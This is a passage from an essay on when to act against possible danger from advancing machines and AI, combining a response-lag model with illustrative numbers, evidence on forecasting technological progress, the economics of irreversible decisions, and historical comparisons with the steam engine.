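The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. It shows how the speed of growth and the response lag work together.

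Suppose the capability of machines doubles every *d* years and becomes dangerous at *K* times today's level. It reaches that level after log₂(*K*) doublings, which take *d* × log₂(*K*) years. If people need *L* years to respond, they have to start at least *L* years before then. Capability doubles *L*/*d* times in those *L* years, so at the latest possible start it is 2^(−*L*/*d*) of the dangerous level.

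Suppose machines become dangerous at a thousand times today's capability, which is about ten doublings away, and a response takes five years. If capability doubles every ten years, the danger is a century away and people can wait about 95 years before acting, at which point machines will have about 71 per cent of the dangerous capability. If capability doubles every nine months, the danger is seven and a half years away and people must act within two and a half years, when machines will have at most about 1 per cent of the dangerous capability.

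| Doubling time | Lag of 1 year | Lag of 5 years | Lag of 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years, as Adams claimed for coal power | 93% | 71% | 6% |
| 1 year, roughly von Neumann's figure for computers | 50% | 3% | practically zero |
| 9 months | 40% | 1% | practically zero |

A machine with 71 per cent of the dangerous capability has probably caused some trouble already. But the last machine people see while there is still time to act may have only 1 per cent, and may be useful, popular and quite safe. This gives a definite meaning to the treatise's remark about fearing none of the existing machines.

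The right-hand column shows that slow growth does not protect people if their institutions respond even more slowly. American states took about forty years to replace their accident law. With a lag that long, people would have to start acting on Adams's steam engines at 6 per cent of the dangerous level.

In this model, how fast a machine works matters much less than how fast newer machines replace it. Von Neumann recalled a saying from the First World War that the admiral of the British battle fleet could "lose the British Empire in one afternoon", but he considered the navies of that time fairly safe against technological surprise. A battle could be over in hours, but an admiralty usually had years to study a rival's new ships.

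### What the model leaves out

The percentages depend on the scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 14 points a year rather than doubling. If systems became dangerous at 250 points, a system five years short of that would score 180, or 72 per cent of the dangerous level. Another measure might put the same system at 1 per cent. The five years are the same on both scales, and the practical issue is whether a machine five years short of being dangerous shows any sign of it, which can't be determined by arithmetic.

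Nobody knows *K* either. Wiener thought it unsafe to say at exactly what level the brain was superior to the machine, and expected that level to keep rising. This uncertainty matters less when capability grows quickly. If the danger lies ten times higher than people believe, they gain about thirty-three years when capability doubles every ten years, but only two and a half when it doubles every nine months. If the danger lies lower than they believe, the error could be disastrous. With nine-month doublings, capability reaches a hundred times today's level in about five years, so if the danger lies there and the lag is five years, people would have to start now.

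People can change the lag, *L*. Wiener retold the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water and is close to drowning when his master comes back. Wiener wrote that if the boy had needed to search the master's library for the spell to stop the broom, he might have drowned before he found it. If he had learned the spell beforehand, he would have needed only seconds. In the model, cutting the lag from five years to one raises the figure from 1 per cent to 40 per cent.

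The percentage depends only on *L*/*d*, the response lag divided by the doubling time, so halving the lag improves it exactly as much as doubling the doubling time. This is a good argument for Ogburn's approach, and for the AI employees' letter of July 2026. Slower growth also postpones the danger. The lag can also grow. If Butler was right about dependence, people who wait will need longer to stop than they would have at the start.

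### Whether the growth will last

The model's boldest assumption is that growth keeps doubling at a steady rate. If growth levels off below the dangerous level, every precaution is wasted. Adams considered this possibility in *A Law of Acceleration*, writing that if the mind behaved like a vegetable, "it must reach its limits of growth". His coal forecast failed because growth levelled off.

A coming limit to growth is hard to see. In the logistic curve, the usual S-shaped model of growth towards a ceiling, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. When a quantity is at a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate is only a tenth lower than at the start, a drop that ordinary ups and downs could easily hide. Yet the quantity can then double little more than three more times.

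Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well trends continue. They took historical costs for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, many chemicals and milk. For each one they chose past dates, calculated the average yearly change in cost over the five years before each date, and projected it up to twenty years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

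Their model treats progress as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. In the simplest version, the variance of the error after *t* years is the variance of one year's shock multiplied by *t* + *t*²/5. The first term comes from new shocks, and the second from estimating the trend from only five yearly changes. A typical error is about 1.1 times a normal yearly shock after one year, three times after five years and ten times after twenty. The real errors were somewhat larger, because good and bad years tended to come in runs.

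Farmer and Lafond also found that fast-improving technologies progressed more erratically. Their figures still imply that the timing of that progress can be forecast more accurately than for slower technologies. Transistor costs fell by about 39 per cent a year, and by the simple formula a typical forecast five years ahead would be wrong by a factor of two, or a year and a half of progress. Solar panel costs fell by about 10 per cent a year, and the typical error would be a factor of 1.6, or nearly five years of progress.

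These results support the first premise over a few years, but much less over several decades. For forecasts more than eleven years ahead, there was some evidence that progress was slightly slower than predicted. Computers may be an exception, since Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computing improved faster than exponentially over long periods.

The sample makes the trends look somewhat better than they are. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, among them petrol, crude oil and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. They judged improvement over each technology's whole history, so someone in the middle of that history, looking at a promising five-year run, could not have known which group the technology would end up in. They report that their basic results did not depend on which data they included,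 but the study is better evidence about technologies that improved than about how often an improving technology stalls.

They also measured cost, which is different from what a machine can do. The choice of measure matters even for coal, Adams's favourite example. People were burning rapidly increasing amounts of coal in 1900, but its inflation-adjusted price rose and fell by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend.

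A related method, Wright's law, ties a product's cost to the total number of units made so far instead of to the date. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), it forecasts only slightly better than a plain time trend. Restraining production should slow improvement if production causes it, but would do little if improvement comes with time regardless. When production grows steadily, the two methods give nearly the same forecast, so we can't tell from their accuracy which explanation is right.

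Experts forecast capabilities as well as costs, but their record is patchy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reviews earlier studies of forecast accuracy. Fye and colleagues found that 38 to 39 per cent of technology forecasts for up to ten years ahead came true on time, but only 14 per cent of those for eleven years or more. They counted a ten-year forecast as on time if the event came within three years of the predicted date. Albright examined forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 and judged about 80 per cent of those on computers and communications correct, but less than half of those in other fields.

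Kott and Perconti asked ten senior US Army scientists to assess 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020, taken from sources that included an adventure novel. The scientists rated the overall accuracy as quite high, but the standard was generous. A forecast counted as fully true if a tested system existed in any advanced country, even if no army had adopted it, and partly true forecasts got partial credit. These results suggest that people can often foresee what will be possible, but they are weaker evidence that people can foresee how much it will matter, which is what somebody watching for danger needs to know.

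The argument from pace is therefore stronger for the next five years than for the next fifty. No study of this kind could support a projection over millions of years, like the one Butler's author makes. Someone who expects danger within a few doublings of a fast-moving technology needs the trend to last only a short time.

### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Economists have a way to compare what people lose by waiting with what they learn in the meantime. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that people could develop but never restore. If people are unsure what the land is worth and may learn more later, preserving it has an extra value because it leaves both choices open. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, reached a similar result. The OECD, an economic organisation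 of mostly rich countries, calls this extra value quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

Suppose a new machine has a 90 per cent chance of bringing a benefit worth 100 and a 10 per cent chance of doing permanent harm worth 600. Using it at once is worth 30 on average, which is 90 minus 60. Suppose also that waiting a year would reduce the benefit by a tenth but reveal whether the machine was safe. People would then use it only if it was safe, and waiting would be worth 81 on average. If they waited a year, learned nothing and used it anyway, they would get only 21. The difference, 60, is the quasi-option value.

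Waiting is so valuable here because the harm is irreversible. If people could undo it easily, they might as well start using the machine and stop when something went wrong, as Collingridge recommended.

But waiting can also cause permanent losses. Suppose a year's delay loses 70 of the 100, because the machine would have cured people who will now die. Waiting is then worth 27, and it is slightly better to go ahead at once. In this example, waiting is better as long as it loses less than two-thirds of the benefit. The OECD notes that policy costs can be irreversible too, as can investment in equipment with a single use, such as a fishing fleet. A government that scrapped factories because of a false alarm would cause a loss of this kind.

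Good's case for building an ultraintelligent machine early has the same structure. If he was right that people might not survive other dangers without it, extinction was possible whether or not the machine was built, and irreversibility alone was not enough reason to choose one risk over the other.

The theory also assumes that people learn by waiting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher imagined information arriving over time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That is reasonable for a forest, which biologists can study while it stands, but less so for machines, since engineers learn a good deal about them by building and using them. Amodei made a similar objection to the pause proposed in 2023. If he was right, pausing for laboratory research had little option value then, but might have much more once the models were capable enough to be worth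 studying.

If people can learn only by building, a small, reversible trial may be better than waiting or going ahead at full scale. The original results were for all-or-nothing choices, and intermediate choices complicate them. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, finds that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised. But the case fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later. Patients who need a treatment this year are in roughly that position.

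### Would it have stopped the steam engine?

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning leads to a conclusion that is plainly wrong. In 1863 steam engines were improving, people depended on them more every year, and nobody could rule out a distant danger. If these facts were enough to justify a halt, people should have given up steam, and with it the railways, much of their food and most of the industry on which later medicine relied.

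Butler's letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, reached its conclusion partly by leaving out the benefits of machines, which anyone deciding whether to scrap them would need to weigh. Butler called the improvement of machines "matter for great congratulation on many grounds", but said the grounds were too obvious to need mentioning.

Steam did harm in the long run, because burning coal has helped warm the world. But von Neumann noted in 1955 that industry had released more than half of its carbon dioxide within the last generation. So people had many decades after 1863 to prevent the warming, and could have done so with far better knowledge and other sources of power.

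The response-lag model leads to the same conclusion about Butler's own fear. His treatise allowed a hundred thousand years for machines to develop, so even a society that needed forty years to respond could have waited for almost all of that time. If AI were to become dangerous in the 2030s, a society with a five-year lag would have to start in the late 2020s or early 2030s, more than 160 years after his 1863 letter. The model can be used to judge when to act as well as whether to, and for steam it did not support acting in 1863, so only dependence on machines could justify starting that early.

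The argument needs several additions if it is not to justify restraining the steam engine as well. It needs a mechanism by which further improvement leads to harm, with some evidence from existing machines or experiments. Butler's author had only an analogy with evolution. It also needs a reason to think the danger could arrive in not much more time than it takes to respond. The likely harm must be permanent, or at least large enough to outweigh whatever people lose by waiting. The remedy should be limited, with a condition for ending it and a plan for what to learn in the meantime, both of which the ban in Erewhon lacked.

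Joy's 2000 proposal meets some of these conditions. He identified a clear mechanism, self-copying, which has real examples in biology, but he set no condition for resuming the research. Amodei's 2026 case meets more of them, with evidence from a real incident, a forecast measured in months and a limited waiting period. People still dispute the forecast and the size of the harm, but they can use evidence to do so.

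The objection that the argument proves too much applies mainly to restraining machines, because a small office that only monitored the progress of steam power from 1863 onwards would not have stopped any railway from being built.

Conditions strict enough to exempt the steam engine may also exempt a real danger, because at 1 per cent of the dangerous level there may be no evidence of a mechanism to find. Research on the neutron, for example, would have been exempt in 1937. By early 1939, physicists could describe how it might lead to a bomb, but Europe was months from war.
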